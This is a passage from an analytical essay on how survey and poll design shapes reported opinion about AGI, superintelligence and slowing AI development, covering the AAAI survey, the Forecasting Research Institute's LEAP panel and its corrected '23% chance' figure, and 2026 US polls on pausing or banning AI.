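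Another question asked whether to halt research on AGI until there is a way to fully control such systems. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), most respondents either did not support a halt or thought nobody could enforce one. If the same people answered both questions, at least 27% of them belonged both to this group and to the 77% who preferred an acceptable risk-benefit profile to the direct pursuit of AGI, because a majority and a group of 77% must overlap by at least that much. A large part of the 77% was therefore cautious about AGI but either did not support a halt or doubted that one could be enforced.

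The halt question is also flawed because "fully control" is a strict condition that few existing technologies meet. A researcher who wants good but imperfect safeguards first would have to say no.

### Middle options elsewhere in the survey

The AAAI survey did offer a neutral answer to some questions. Asked whether organisations would be reluctant to deploy AI systems without more convincing evaluations, 58% of respondents agreed, 17% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. On whether a lack of rigour in evaluation was holding back research, 17% were neutral.

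If a quarter of the respondents on each side had chosen a neutral answer instead, the result would have been 58% for an acceptable risk-benefit profile, 17% for AGI and 25% for neither, which still leaves a majority for the first goal. An option such as "AGI, but only with acceptable risks" would be more likely to eliminate that majority, because most of the people choosing it would probably come from the 77% who chose an acceptable risk-benefit profile. If just over a third of that 77% switched, fewer than half of all respondents would still give the original answer.

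Some of the survey's other questions are leading. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the report's chapter on hype, lists the question "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?", which assumes that there is a mismatch between perceptions and reality and that it does harm. The chapter reports that 90% agreed the mismatch was hindering research, a figure that combines those who said that hype drives the direction of research (74%), that theoretical work suffers (12%) and that fewer students are interested in academic research (4%). Asking first whether the mismatch had any effect, good or bad, would be a better test.

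### The case for making people choose

AAAI's question is flawed, but there is good reason to make people choose between goals, because they often endorse every goal when they don't have to choose. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* reports a 2023 survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, who rated 50 statements about what companies developing AGI should do. On average, they agreed with all 50. Almost everyone (98%) agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit it.

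This result was useful to GovAI, which ran the survey, because it was looking for practices with wide support. GovAI's *New Survey* reports a response rate of 55.4%, and the scale included "I don't know", so respondents did not have to invent an opinion. But a company with enough staff for only ten of the 50 measures would learn little from the result about which ten to choose. Average ratings can rank the measures, but when most ratings are near the top of the scale, the ranking may depend on small differences in how people use the scale.

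The AAAI survey is an even closer example. Respondents rated the value of research on human-level reasoning and, separately, of research on reasoning in particular domains. 41.6% called a focus on human-level reasoning valuable and 47% called it essential. For particular domains, the figures were 49.6% and 42.8%. If the same people answered both questions, at least 81% rated both valuable or essential. A funding agency that could afford only one of these programmes would learn almost nothing from the ratings about which to choose. A forced choice would have given it some guidance, but would have hidden that most respondents valued both.

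Asking people to set priorities can also reveal conditions that general questions miss. In March 2026 the US non-profit Just Capital asked members of the American public to prioritise AI issues rather than say how they felt about AI overall. It concluded that their support depended on companies showing that they were managing the risks responsibly and benefiting society.

A forced choice is most informative when the options compete for resources such as money, computing power or researchers' time. AAAI's two goals don't have to compete for any of these. The result is still informative, because 23% of respondents chose the direct pursuit of AGI even though the alternative was so easy to accept. Some may have ignored the reference to risk or thought AGI's benefits obviously outweighed it, but few of them can be hostile to AGI.

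### Fairer versions of the question

A simple improvement would be to define AGI and ask about it alone: "Should researchers try to build AGI?" The answers could be "yes, as soon as possible", "yes, but only after showing that it would be safe", "no, never" and "don't know". This would separate people who object to AGI from those who object only to building it carelessly. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* describes a poll of the US public in which 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Researchers may well think differently. The 64% also combines two answers that a survey should report separately, because "not yet" and "never" lead to different policies.

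A survey could test whether researchers value generality for its own sake by holding risk constant. It might describe two research programmes with the same, acceptable level of risk, one aiming at AGI and the other at systems that each do one kind of task well, and ask which should get more funding. Respondents could also answer "the same amount" or "neither". If support for the AGI programme were far above 23%, many of AAAI's respondents were probably worried about risk and had no objection to general systems. However, respondents who think AGI could never be as safe as a specialised system would have to accept a premise they reject, which Dietterich refused to do in AI Impacts' survey.

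A third version would ask respondents to divide 100 points of research funding between AGI, specialised systems, safety and reliability, basic theory, and anything else they name. This would show how strong their priorities are, whereas AAAI's 77% would include both someone who gives safety 55 points and AGI 45 and someone who gives AGI nothing. But people tend to spread points across whatever categories they see, so listing safety and reliability separately would probably increase their combined share.

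A survey could also let researchers describe their goals in their own words. Tahaei and colleagues piloted a questionnaire that asks what respondents would want from an AI system they could create with "a magic wand", and then how that system could put them or someone else at risk. Respondents can express both what they want and what worries them about it, which AAAI's question makes difficult. Group discussions have the same advantage. The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), a US computing group, began a series of roundtables with researchers at AAAI's 2025 conference, and its report *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) draws on them. But the report presents its authors' ideas, which the discussions influenced, so it can't establish how many researchers hold a given view.

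AAAI could test its original wording with a split-ballot experiment. Half of the respondents would see the original two answers, and the other half would see the AGI answer changed to "AGI with an acceptable risk-benefit profile". If the share choosing AGI rose sharply from 23% in the second group, the original result was mostly due to the mention of risk.

### AI tools or superintelligence

No published survey of researchers appears to have offered the starker choice between "AI tools" that people control and "godlike AI", a superintelligence that might control people. The closest is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which compared 111 experts' reactions to arguments about AI safety. Their opinions fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent.

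These clusters come from an analysis of answers to many questions, and respondents did not choose between them. They also concern what experts think AI is or will become, not what they want. A researcher who expects uncontrollable agents may be the one most eager to build tools instead. The survey therefore does not show what share of experts "want tools".

Such a question would have to describe superintelligence without favoring either answer. *Keep the Future Human* argues for building other kinds of AI instead of AGI and superintelligence. It claims that overwhelming majorities of the public do not want smarter-than-human AI that will take their jobs, concentrate power in a few companies and eventually threaten their species. Almost nobody would choose an option described that way, even people who would like a smarter-than-human system that did none of those things. Calling superintelligence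 "godlike" would also suggest power beyond human control. A description that mentioned only cured diseases and cheap energy would be just as misleading in the other direction.

"Tool" is not neutral either, because it implies that people stay in charge. Rossi told Brodsky that if AGI implies replacing people, AI should augment human intelligence instead. Her condition suggests that it would be better to ask separately how capable the system should be and how much control people should have over it. Respondents could then ask for a very capable system under firm human control, which they can't do when choosing between tools and gods. Such a system might not be possible, but a survey about goals should still record that they want it.

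### A website survey on wanting superintelligence

In 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, asked people directly whether they wanted superintelligent AI to exist, defining it as "general intelligence far beyond human level". *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents answers from the first 14,866 people to take the survey, which accompanied *Life 3.0*, a book by Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute.

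The introduction to the question includes an argument for each side but presents them unequally. Tegmark states in his own voice that everything we love about civilisation is "arguably the product of intelligence", so machine intelligence could help us do even better. He then writes that "some worry" that the machines would end up controlling us. An introduction that reversed the order and the attribution might read: "Machines far more intelligent than people could end up controlling us. But some hope that they would improve on everything we love about civilisation." Because both versions contain the same considerations, a split-ballot experiment could measure how much the presentation matters.

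The 14,866 respondents had come across the survey and chosen to take it, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about 0.8 percentage points, is meaningless here. Many were probably readers of the book or followers of the institute. Such people may be unusually excited by superintelligence, unusually frightened of it, or both, so it is hard to guess which way this pushed the answers. The page also showed the running results above the invitation to take part, so visitors could see them before answering.

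Respondents had to decide whether they wanted superintelligence before knowing who would control it, because the page lists control as a separate, later topic. Someone who would welcome a superintelligence under democratic control but dread one owned by a single company had to choose which of the two to judge. Tegmark also asked people which of 12 scenarios from his book they preferred, including some in which superintelligence never arrives. This gave them more options than AAAI's two goals, although Tegmark had written all 12 himself.

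## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: three fixed scenarios reported as probabilities

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave a panel of experts three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, with no option for "none of these". Respondents forecast what share of the panel would later choose each description as the best match, rather than saying which one they thought would come true. The institute published the answers as probabilities, including a "23% chance" of rapid progress, and changed the wording after critics pointed out that it had not asked anyone for a probability.

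The institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to collect forecasts that it can later check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the panel's first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. They took a median of 44 minutes to complete each survey. Members of the public also took part, as did "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments.

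### Three versions of 2030

Respondents had to consider what AI would be able to do, regardless of how many people used it. A capability counted only if a system could do the work for no more than a human professional's salary and, in most cases, at least as reliably.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student, but rarely a new solution to a hard problem | Fast improvements in areas such as solar cells, with human assistants | Years of research done in days, weeks or months, including custom cancer cures |
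| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person eight hours | Almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
| Driving | No car that can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis that can go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis 99.9% safer than human drivers, even off-road |
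| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast as most people | Do this in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

At the end of 2030, the institute plans to ask the panel which of the three scenarios comes closest to what AI can do by then. It will score the forecasts against the share of panelists who choose each scenario. On average, the experts forecast 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves about 49% for moderate progress.

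### Nothing below "slow"

Bouchard (2025) criticised the question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum four days after the report came out. Bouchard argued that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, and that respondents who expected less had no suitable option. Murphy and colleagues had summarised the same scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels". Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, added in the forum discussion that some panellists thought AI had already reached that scenario.

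Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, replied that the question asked only for the best match, so "slow progress" would still be the closest of the three if AI hardly improved by 2030. The question therefore covers every outcome, but "slow" includes everything from complete stagnation to all the abilities in the first column of the table. So the 28% is neither the chance that progress will stall nor the chance that AI will acquire those abilities. Tereick conceded that the institute could have added an option for progress that fell short of all three scenarios.

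Bouchard also suspected an anchoring effect, in which the options influence people's expectations. A list that runs from "slow" to "rapid" may suggest that the first scenario is a cautious forecast and the second a normal one. Tereick saw no sign in the answers that most respondents found the slow scenario too ambitious for the lowest option. But as Bouchard replied, nobody can detect such an effect from one version of a question. AI Impacts would not have discovered the gap between HLMI and FAOL if it had asked about only one of them.

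Murphy defended the choice by saying that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other questions allowed for very low forecasts. The team had tried versions with a section on current capabilities, but these also added to the work. The concern is reasonable for a survey that already takes 44 minutes, but a split-ballot experiment would have required only half the panel to read a fourth scenario, in which AI barely improves.

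### The slow scenario after a year of progress

Bouchard personally guessed that AI had much less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of acquiring the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030. For software and research, that guess now looks far too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in a survey from November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving only 5 of 15 problems, so the result is weak evidence by itself.

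Longer tasks are a better comparison, because the slow scenario has AI completing half of all eight-hour freelance software jobs. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate in May 2026 on software tasks that take human experts about three hours. By late 2026, AI agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

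AI progress in mathematics has gone even further beyond the slow scenario, in which AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways. By late 2026, AI systems had solved several well-known open problems.

Progress in software and mathematics is weak evidence of progress in household robots. In a comment on a later forum post, Bouchard noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. But the slow scenario requires much less, because its robots can be slow, work only in some homes and need occasional help.

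The slow scenario was therefore not too ambitious overall, and in some areas it was too modest. Bouchard's objection to the missing option still holds, because respondents in 2025 did not know how fast AI would improve. Because software and robots are combined in one scenario, panellists in 2030 who agree on all the facts may still choose different scenarios if AI has made rapid progress in mathematics but slow progress in housework.

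### Forecasting a vote and forecasting an event

This kind of disagreement is why a forecast of the vote is not a probability. Bouchard compared the question to an election forecast, where a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote could easily have an 80% or 90% chance of winning.

Suppose a panellist, Clara, is 95% sure that moderate progress will be the correct description in 2030 and gives rapid progress the other 5%. In either case, she expects her colleagues to disagree about which description is correct.

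| | Vote for slow | Vote for moderate | Vote for rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is moderate (95% likely) | 29% | 50% | 21% |
| If progress is rapid (5% likely) | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Clara's forecast | 28% | 49% | 23% |

Clara's forecast for "rapid" is 0.95 × 21 + 0.05 × 60, or about 23%. Another panellist, Dan, expects everyone to agree in 2030 on which scenario happened, but he is unsure which it will be. He gives slow progress a 28% chance, moderate progress 49% and rapid progress 23%. Clara and Dan submit the same forecast, which also matches the experts' averages, but Dan thinks rapid progress is more than four times as likely as Clara does.

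In general, let *p* be the probability that progress will be rapid, *h* the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it was, and *f* the share that would choose it if it wasn't. The expected vote for "rapid" is

$$v = ph + (1-p)f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{v-f}{h-f}.$$

*v* equals *p* at every value of *p* only if *h* is 100% and *f* is zero, as Dan assumes. For Clara, *h* is 60% and *f* is 21%, so a vote of 23% corresponds to a probability of 5%. If she lowered *f* to 5%, the same vote would correspond to a probability of 33%. The published 23% could therefore be too high or too low an estimate of the chance of rapid progress.

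Dan's answer may seem odd, since he expects the vote for "rapid" to be either 0% or 100%. Bouchard raised this problem with the example of a volcano. If volcanologists were asked what share of them would say in 2050 that it had erupted, someone who thought an eruption 51% likely should apparently answer 100%. Whether that is the best answer depends on the scoring. According to titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute scores this question by the square of the error. If Dan answers *x*, his expected penalty is

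$$0.23(1-x)^2 + 0.77x^2,$$

which is smallest when *x* is 0.23. With this scoring, a forecast of the vote does reveal the probability, provided that everyone will agree on what happened. Volcanologists would agree about an eruption, but panellists already disagree about whether AI has reached the slow scenario. If the institute scored the plain size of the error instead, Dan's best forecast for "rapid" would be zero.

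Few respondents are likely to have worked this out. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages and didn't end with a reminder of what respondents were forecasting. The instructions also asked respondents to select the scenario that best represented their own views, which is different from predicting a vote. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted he had misread the question. If others did the same, the average of 23% mixes forecasts of the vote with probabilities of rapid progress.

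### The correction

The institute's report described the question inconsistently, as titotal found. A footnote defined the answers as the probability that panellists would choose each scenario, while the main text presented them as the chance that the world would match it. These two probabilities can differ a lot. In titotal's example, someone thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if it happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. That person should give a 36% chance that the panel will choose "rapid".

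Murphy at first agreed only to add that each scenario was the "best matching" of the three, and defended calling the results probabilities. By 2 December 2025, after further discussion with titotal, the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. The new wording fits the question, but readers can no longer learn from it how likely the experts think rapid progress is, which is probably what most readers want to know.

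The earlier interpretation had already spread. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* treated the figure as the odds experts gave the technology leaders' timeline. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the "23% chance" in a blog post that December.

The institute chose this design because it wants to reward accurate forecasters. In 2030 people may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but they can still count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, also argued that the question separates an expert's own view from that of the panel. Even if Bob will choose "rapid" whatever happens, it is useful to know what he thinks his colleagues will say. But titotal replied that one question can't separate the two, because a forecast of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and is unsure about AI, or from someone who thinks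 the panel will answer at random.

As a solution, titotal proposed asking several questions. Respondents would first give their own probability for each scenario, which the institute couldn't score. They would then give the chance that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice, or the share of the panel that would agree with them if progress was rapid. The institute could score these answers. Clara and Dan would answer the first question differently, and their other answers would show how much each trusted the panel.

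Karger thought critics had exaggerated the importance of the error, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings. This is fair for the comparison with technology leaders. Even without the 23%, the panel clearly expected slower change than some of those leaders. The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, while some industry leaders predicted unemployment of 10% to 20%. But only a few of the report's 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and the one that produced the 23% had the most quotable result.

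### What changed in later surveys

In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI more clearly. Respondents gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. The median expert said 80%, and the median forecast for when this would happen, if it did, was 2050. A question like this about the rapid scenario would distinguish Clara, who would answer 5%, from Dan, who would answer 23%. The institute also limited its definition of AGI to non-physical work, so that slow progress in robotics would not complicate the panel's decision. The answers are still forecasts of what the panel will say, not direct estimates of when AGI will arrive.

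The panel returned to the three scenarios in February 2026, when the experts' median forecasts were about 24% for slow progress, 50% for moderate and 20% for rapid. These figures are close to the 2025 averages, but medians and averages are not directly comparable, and the panel's membership had changed.

A question about AI's impact by 2040 is better for measuring changes of opinion. In both 2025 and 2026, respondents divided 100% probability among six levels of importance. The lowest was a "technology of the month", such as a leading brand of windscreen wipers, and the highest was an event as momentous as the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, where 8 stands for a technology as important as electricity.

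The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun to use its scenarios as assumptions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions on catastrophes and other harms, and respondents had to consider a particular scenario when answering many of them. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, also from the institute, does the same for benefits such as longer lives. Respondents can answer these questions without predicting a vote or deciding how likely rapid progress is. But a forecast that life expectancy will rise by ten years under rapid progress applies only if rapid progress happens, so anyone quoting it has to include that condition.

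## Polls on whether to slow, pause or stop AI

In autumn 2026, three polls asked Americans about the speed of AI development, and two of them seem to contradict each other. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In November, *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reported that 58% of people surveyed by the polling firm Blue Rose Research said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. A poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, came between the two. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of adults in that poll held this view.

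| | CBS News | AP-NORC | Blue Rose Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 18 September | 24–28 September, published 8 October | Reported 28 November |
| Sample | US public | 2,140 US adults from a probability panel | Just over 2,000 people, chosen to represent US adults |
| Subject | Slowing or stopping AI development | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast, too slow or at about the right pace | Pushing a button to stop AI from advancing |
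| Result | Americans want to slow it but not stop it | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | 58% would push the button |

The AP-NORC question is about the current pace of AI development, not what should be done about it. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want the government to slow it down, want help for workers who lose their jobs, or not trust politicians to interfere. In the same poll, 39% said they trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI. The 64% is therefore compatible with both other results.

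### How people can want to slow AI and still push the button

The CBS and Blue Rose polls could both be accurate even if nobody changed their mind between September and November. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 people rank three policies: continuing at the present speed, slowing down, and stopping.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Stop | Slow down | Carry on |
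| 43 | Slow down | Stop | Carry on |
| 22 | Slow down | Carry on | Stop |
| 20 | Carry on | Slow down | Stop |

If a pollster asks 100 people whether AI development should carry on, slow down or stop, 65 choose slowing down and only 15 choose stopping. The pollster reports that people want to slow AI but not stop it. If the only options are stopping and carrying on, the 15 still choose stopping, and so do the 43 who would prefer slowing down but like carrying on least. The pollster then reports 58% support for stopping AI, although 85 of the 100 would rather slow it than stop it.

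Teslo cites the 58% as evidence of broad support for slowing down. This is a fair inference because most people who would stop AI would presumably accept slower development if stopping weren't an option. But the question leaves out people who want slower development and would not push the button, so it could understate support for slowing and overstate support for stopping.

### What the button leaves out

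A real policy would need to specify several details that a button leaves out, such as whether the stop is permanent. A person who wants a two-year pause might push the button only if they thought someone could restart AI development later.

Another result from the Blue Rose survey suggests that some people did have a temporary stop in mind. Only 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist. Nobody could build such agents if AI stopped advancing for good, so everyone who wants a permanent stop should be in that 45%. If the same people answered both questions, at least 13% of respondents would push the button without ruling out superintelligent agents. They may have been thinking of a pause or been unsure about superintelligence.

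In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, just under two thirds of US adults favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. If everyone answered both questions, more than a third must have supported both, so some people who endorse a pause would also accept continued development under strict rules. A yes-or-no question about a pause does not let them say which they prefer.

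Respondents had to imagine whether the button would stop AI everywhere, which would remove the fear that China will get ahead, or stop only American companies, which would make that fear worse. The button also works instantly and costs nothing to enforce, whereas an actual ban would need inspectors, penalties and some way of detecting secret projects. People who like the idea of stopping AI might change their minds when they hear what a ban would involve.

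Some of these omissions probably raised the 58% figure and others lowered it, so there is no obvious correction. Other questions in the survey may also have affected the result. Blue Rose asked about futures that AI companies describe as success, and 65% of respondents opposed a world without work, while 72% opposed legal rights for AI. If the button question came after such questions, respondents had just been thinking about outcomes that most of them opposed.

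### Samples and events

The samples are unlikely to explain much of the difference. All three polls were about the American public, and two other pollsters got nearly the same answer as AP-NORC when they asked about the pace of AI. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. YouGov (2026) found 65% in a poll that ended on 1 June. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, while Pew and AP-NORC use probability samples, so how people are recruited seems to make little difference to this question. CBS News (2026) also used YouGov for an earlier poll on AI in May, which had 2,064 respondents.

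These results also limit how much opinion can have moved. The share saying "too fast" stayed between 63% and 65% from February to late September, despite rapid progress in AI. Other measures shifted slightly. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. Even if that increase was real and continued at the same rate until late November, it would add only about seven points.

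The total has stayed steady, but the difference between the parties may have grown. In YouGov's poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, the AP-NORC figures were 76% and 54%. A political argument could have caused this. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump opposed one because of competition with China. Republicans may have followed the president. However, some pollsters count independents who lean towards a party as its supporters and others don't, so the two polls' figures may not be directly comparable.

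Differences between age groups are even less consistent. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, whereas younger adults in YouGov's poll were more likely to be content with the pace. The overall figure in these polls is much more reliable than the breakdowns.

The response format affected how many people chose the less common answers. Pew offered "not sure", which 16% chose, while 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. In the AP-NORC poll, the three opinions account for 99% of respondents, with 27% choosing "about right" and 8% "too slow". People who would have said "not sure" seem to have gone almost entirely to these two answers. If they had split like everyone else, "too fast" would have reached 75%. The polls were seven months apart, so this is not a clean test, but it suggests that undecided people don't always follow the majority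 when they have to choose an answer.

### A ban with two different alternatives

The AI Policy Institute, a US research and polling group, came closer to testing how the alternatives offered affect people's answers. On 10 and 11 June 2026 it surveyed 1,007 likely voters, recruited from opt-in online panels. It described three policies and asked voters to choose between them two at a time, or to answer "not sure".

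- **No regulation:** AI developers face no additional rules, and users are responsible for anything illegal they do with AI.
- **Guardrails:** Developers must build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures against bioweapons and loss of human control.
- **Ban:** Building systems more powerful than today's is illegal "for the time being", until further research proves that they would be safe.

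AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which lists every question and its results, gives the following figures.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

The two questions that include the ban describe it in almost the same way, but support for it is 63% in one and 21% in the other. That 42-point difference is much bigger than most wording effects in the classic experiments. The two questions offer different choices, so this isn't a framing effect in the strict sense. A respondent can consistently rank guardrails first, the ban second and no regulation last. The invented example of the button shows the same pattern.

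The AI Policy Institute appears to have asked everyone all three questions. If so, at most 21% of voters chose the ban over both no regulation and guardrails, so at least two thirds of the 63% who chose it over no regulation did not choose it over guardrails. The institute draws a similar conclusion in its report on the survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), where it interprets the 63% as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition".

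Support for a ban also depended on the alternative when the survey asked about data centres. Of the voters surveyed, 57% would ban new data centres from their community if the alternative was data centres with no AI rules. When the alternative was data centres with guardrails, 38% still wanted the ban and 47% preferred the guardrails. Support fell less than it did for a ban on advanced AI, possibly because a local ban is a more familiar idea.

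These results weaken the Blue Rose figure as evidence that Americans want to stop AI. Its button question offers only the equivalent of a ban or no new rules, and 58% is close to the 63% that the institute found for that choice. Blue Rose might have got a much lower figure if it had offered strict safety rules as a third option.

### Whether the institute gives both sides

The institute says in its report that it paired most policy options with their strongest objections, and that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but its list of questions only partly supports these claims.

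Eight questions do include an argument from supporters and another from critics. For example, before asking about a formal safety review of advanced models, the institute says that supporters want to check them for serious risks, as with other products that affect public safety, and that opponents expect red tape, slower innovation and too much government control. The review was supported by 65% and opposed by 19%. Support across the eight questions ranged from 55% to 71%.

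The three questions about guardrails, the ban and no regulation include no objections, and their descriptions are uneven. The guardrails option lists two frightening things it would prevent but no drawbacks, while the no-regulation option includes no benefits, such as cheaper or faster innovation. Voters who had heard that guardrails could delay new medicines might have been less enthusiastic about them, although it is hard to believe this would have reversed a result of 78% to 8%.

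The survey's highest figures come from three agree-or-disagree statements, also presented without counterarguments. Of the voters surveyed, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 84% agreed with a statement that follows a claim of "a serious risk of losing control" with a call for Congress to address it. A voter who doubts that risk has no good way to answer the second statement. Acquiescence probably accounts for some of this support.

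82% of voters agreed with the third statement, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, but only 21% chose a ban until research proves more powerful systems safe. The ban would immediately apply to anything more powerful than today's AI, while "should not build" need not mean a law against building. But the main difference is probably that voters could agree with the statement without giving anything up, while those who chose the ban had to give up guardrails.

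The range of 59% to 78% that the institute presents as the effect of framing on support for federal oversight also reflects differences between the policies. 59% supported having government experts test the most advanced models, while 71% supported a law requiring companies to run safety tests themselves. People who distrust the government could sensibly support the law and oppose government testing. To measure framing alone, the institute would have to keep the policy the same and give the arguments to only half of its respondents.

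One of the eight balanced questions also suggests how voters might respond to the button if it mentioned other countries. The institute asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards and told voters that opponents say this could slow progress while "adversaries like China" continued without restrictions. Support was 55% and opposition 26%, the weakest result of the eight. The mention of China could be one reason, but voters may also dislike international agreements in general.

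### Polls on a pause in 2023

Polls from 2023 come closer to comparing different wordings of the same question. In March of that year, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems. YouGov asked Americans about such a pause using three versions of the question. Support was between 58% and 61%, and opposition between 19% and 23%. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Another included a short statement of opposition and still got 60% support and 21% opposition.

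In April, Rethink Priorities asked its own version, which played down the number of signatories and mentioned opponents. Support was 51%, with 25% against, 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know. Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain the slightly lower support. But mentioning the opposition made hardly any difference in YouGov's results, which casts some doubt on that explanation. Leaving out the large number of signatories could have had an effect, as could offering a neutral answer.

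The two organisations also reached different people. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults from Prolific and adjusted the results statistically to match the population. The full report on the April poll, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), compares another of its results with a Monmouth University poll from January. Both polls asked, in almost the same words, whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth found 55% in favour and 41% against, while Rethink Priorities found 70% and 21%. If two polls can differ by 15 points on nearly the same question, a gap of 7 to 10 points on the pause could have come from something other than the wording.

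Wording can also affect a poll's results without changing the headline figure. In an invented example, 70% favour slowing AI down whether the question is short or detailed, but the share who want to speed it up is 10% with the short question and 20% with the detailed one. The added detail has given some undecided people a reason to favour speed, and the ratio between the two sides has fallen from 7 to 1 to 3.5 to 1. A reader who saw only the 70% would conclude that the wording made no difference.

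Adding arguments or naming supporters moved answers in the pause polls by a few points, perhaps ten at most. Support for the ban differed much more, by 42 points (21% versus 63%), depending on the alternative offered.

### Varying several features at once

When people can only accept or reject a whole policy in a poll, researchers can't tell which part of it they like. In a conjoint experiment, respondents instead choose between two imaginary policies whose features vary at random. Because each feature appears in many combinations, researchers can estimate how much it affects the choice.

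Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Respondents compared policies for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading a balanced description of the benefits and risks in each area. The eight possible policies put either safety or innovation first, left regulation to either governments or technology firms, and were either national or international.

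Safety mattered most to respondents, who were 12 percentage points more likely across all seven countries to choose a policy if it put safety before innovation. Favoring governments over firms, or international over national regulation, made only about a quarter as much difference.

The 12 points may look small beside the large majorities in other polls, but the two kinds of figure are not comparable. A policy that puts safety first often competes with another that also does so, and then safety can't decide the result. A difference of 12 points means that people chose safety-first policies about 56% of the time and innovation-first policies about 44%. Suppose half of the pairs differed in their aim, and let *x* be the share of those pairs in which the safety-first policy won. In the other half, such a policy wins 50% of the time on average, so

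$$0.56 = \tfrac12\times 0.50+\tfrac12\,x,$$

which makes *x* 62%. When safety and innovation competed directly, safety therefore won about six times out of ten. That is a clear preference, but far from unanimous, and some people evidently chose an innovation-first policy because they liked its other features.

The American answers show why separating the features is useful. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety and preferred governments to firms, but had no clear preference between national and international regulation. If a pollster asked them about an international agreement on AI safety, a majority might well say yes, but the experiment suggests that they would do so mostly because of the word "safety" and that a purely national safety law would be about as popular.

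Respondents also rated each policy separately from 1 to 7. Even the less popular features had average ratings above the midpoint, so the ratings alone would have shown little about people's priorities.

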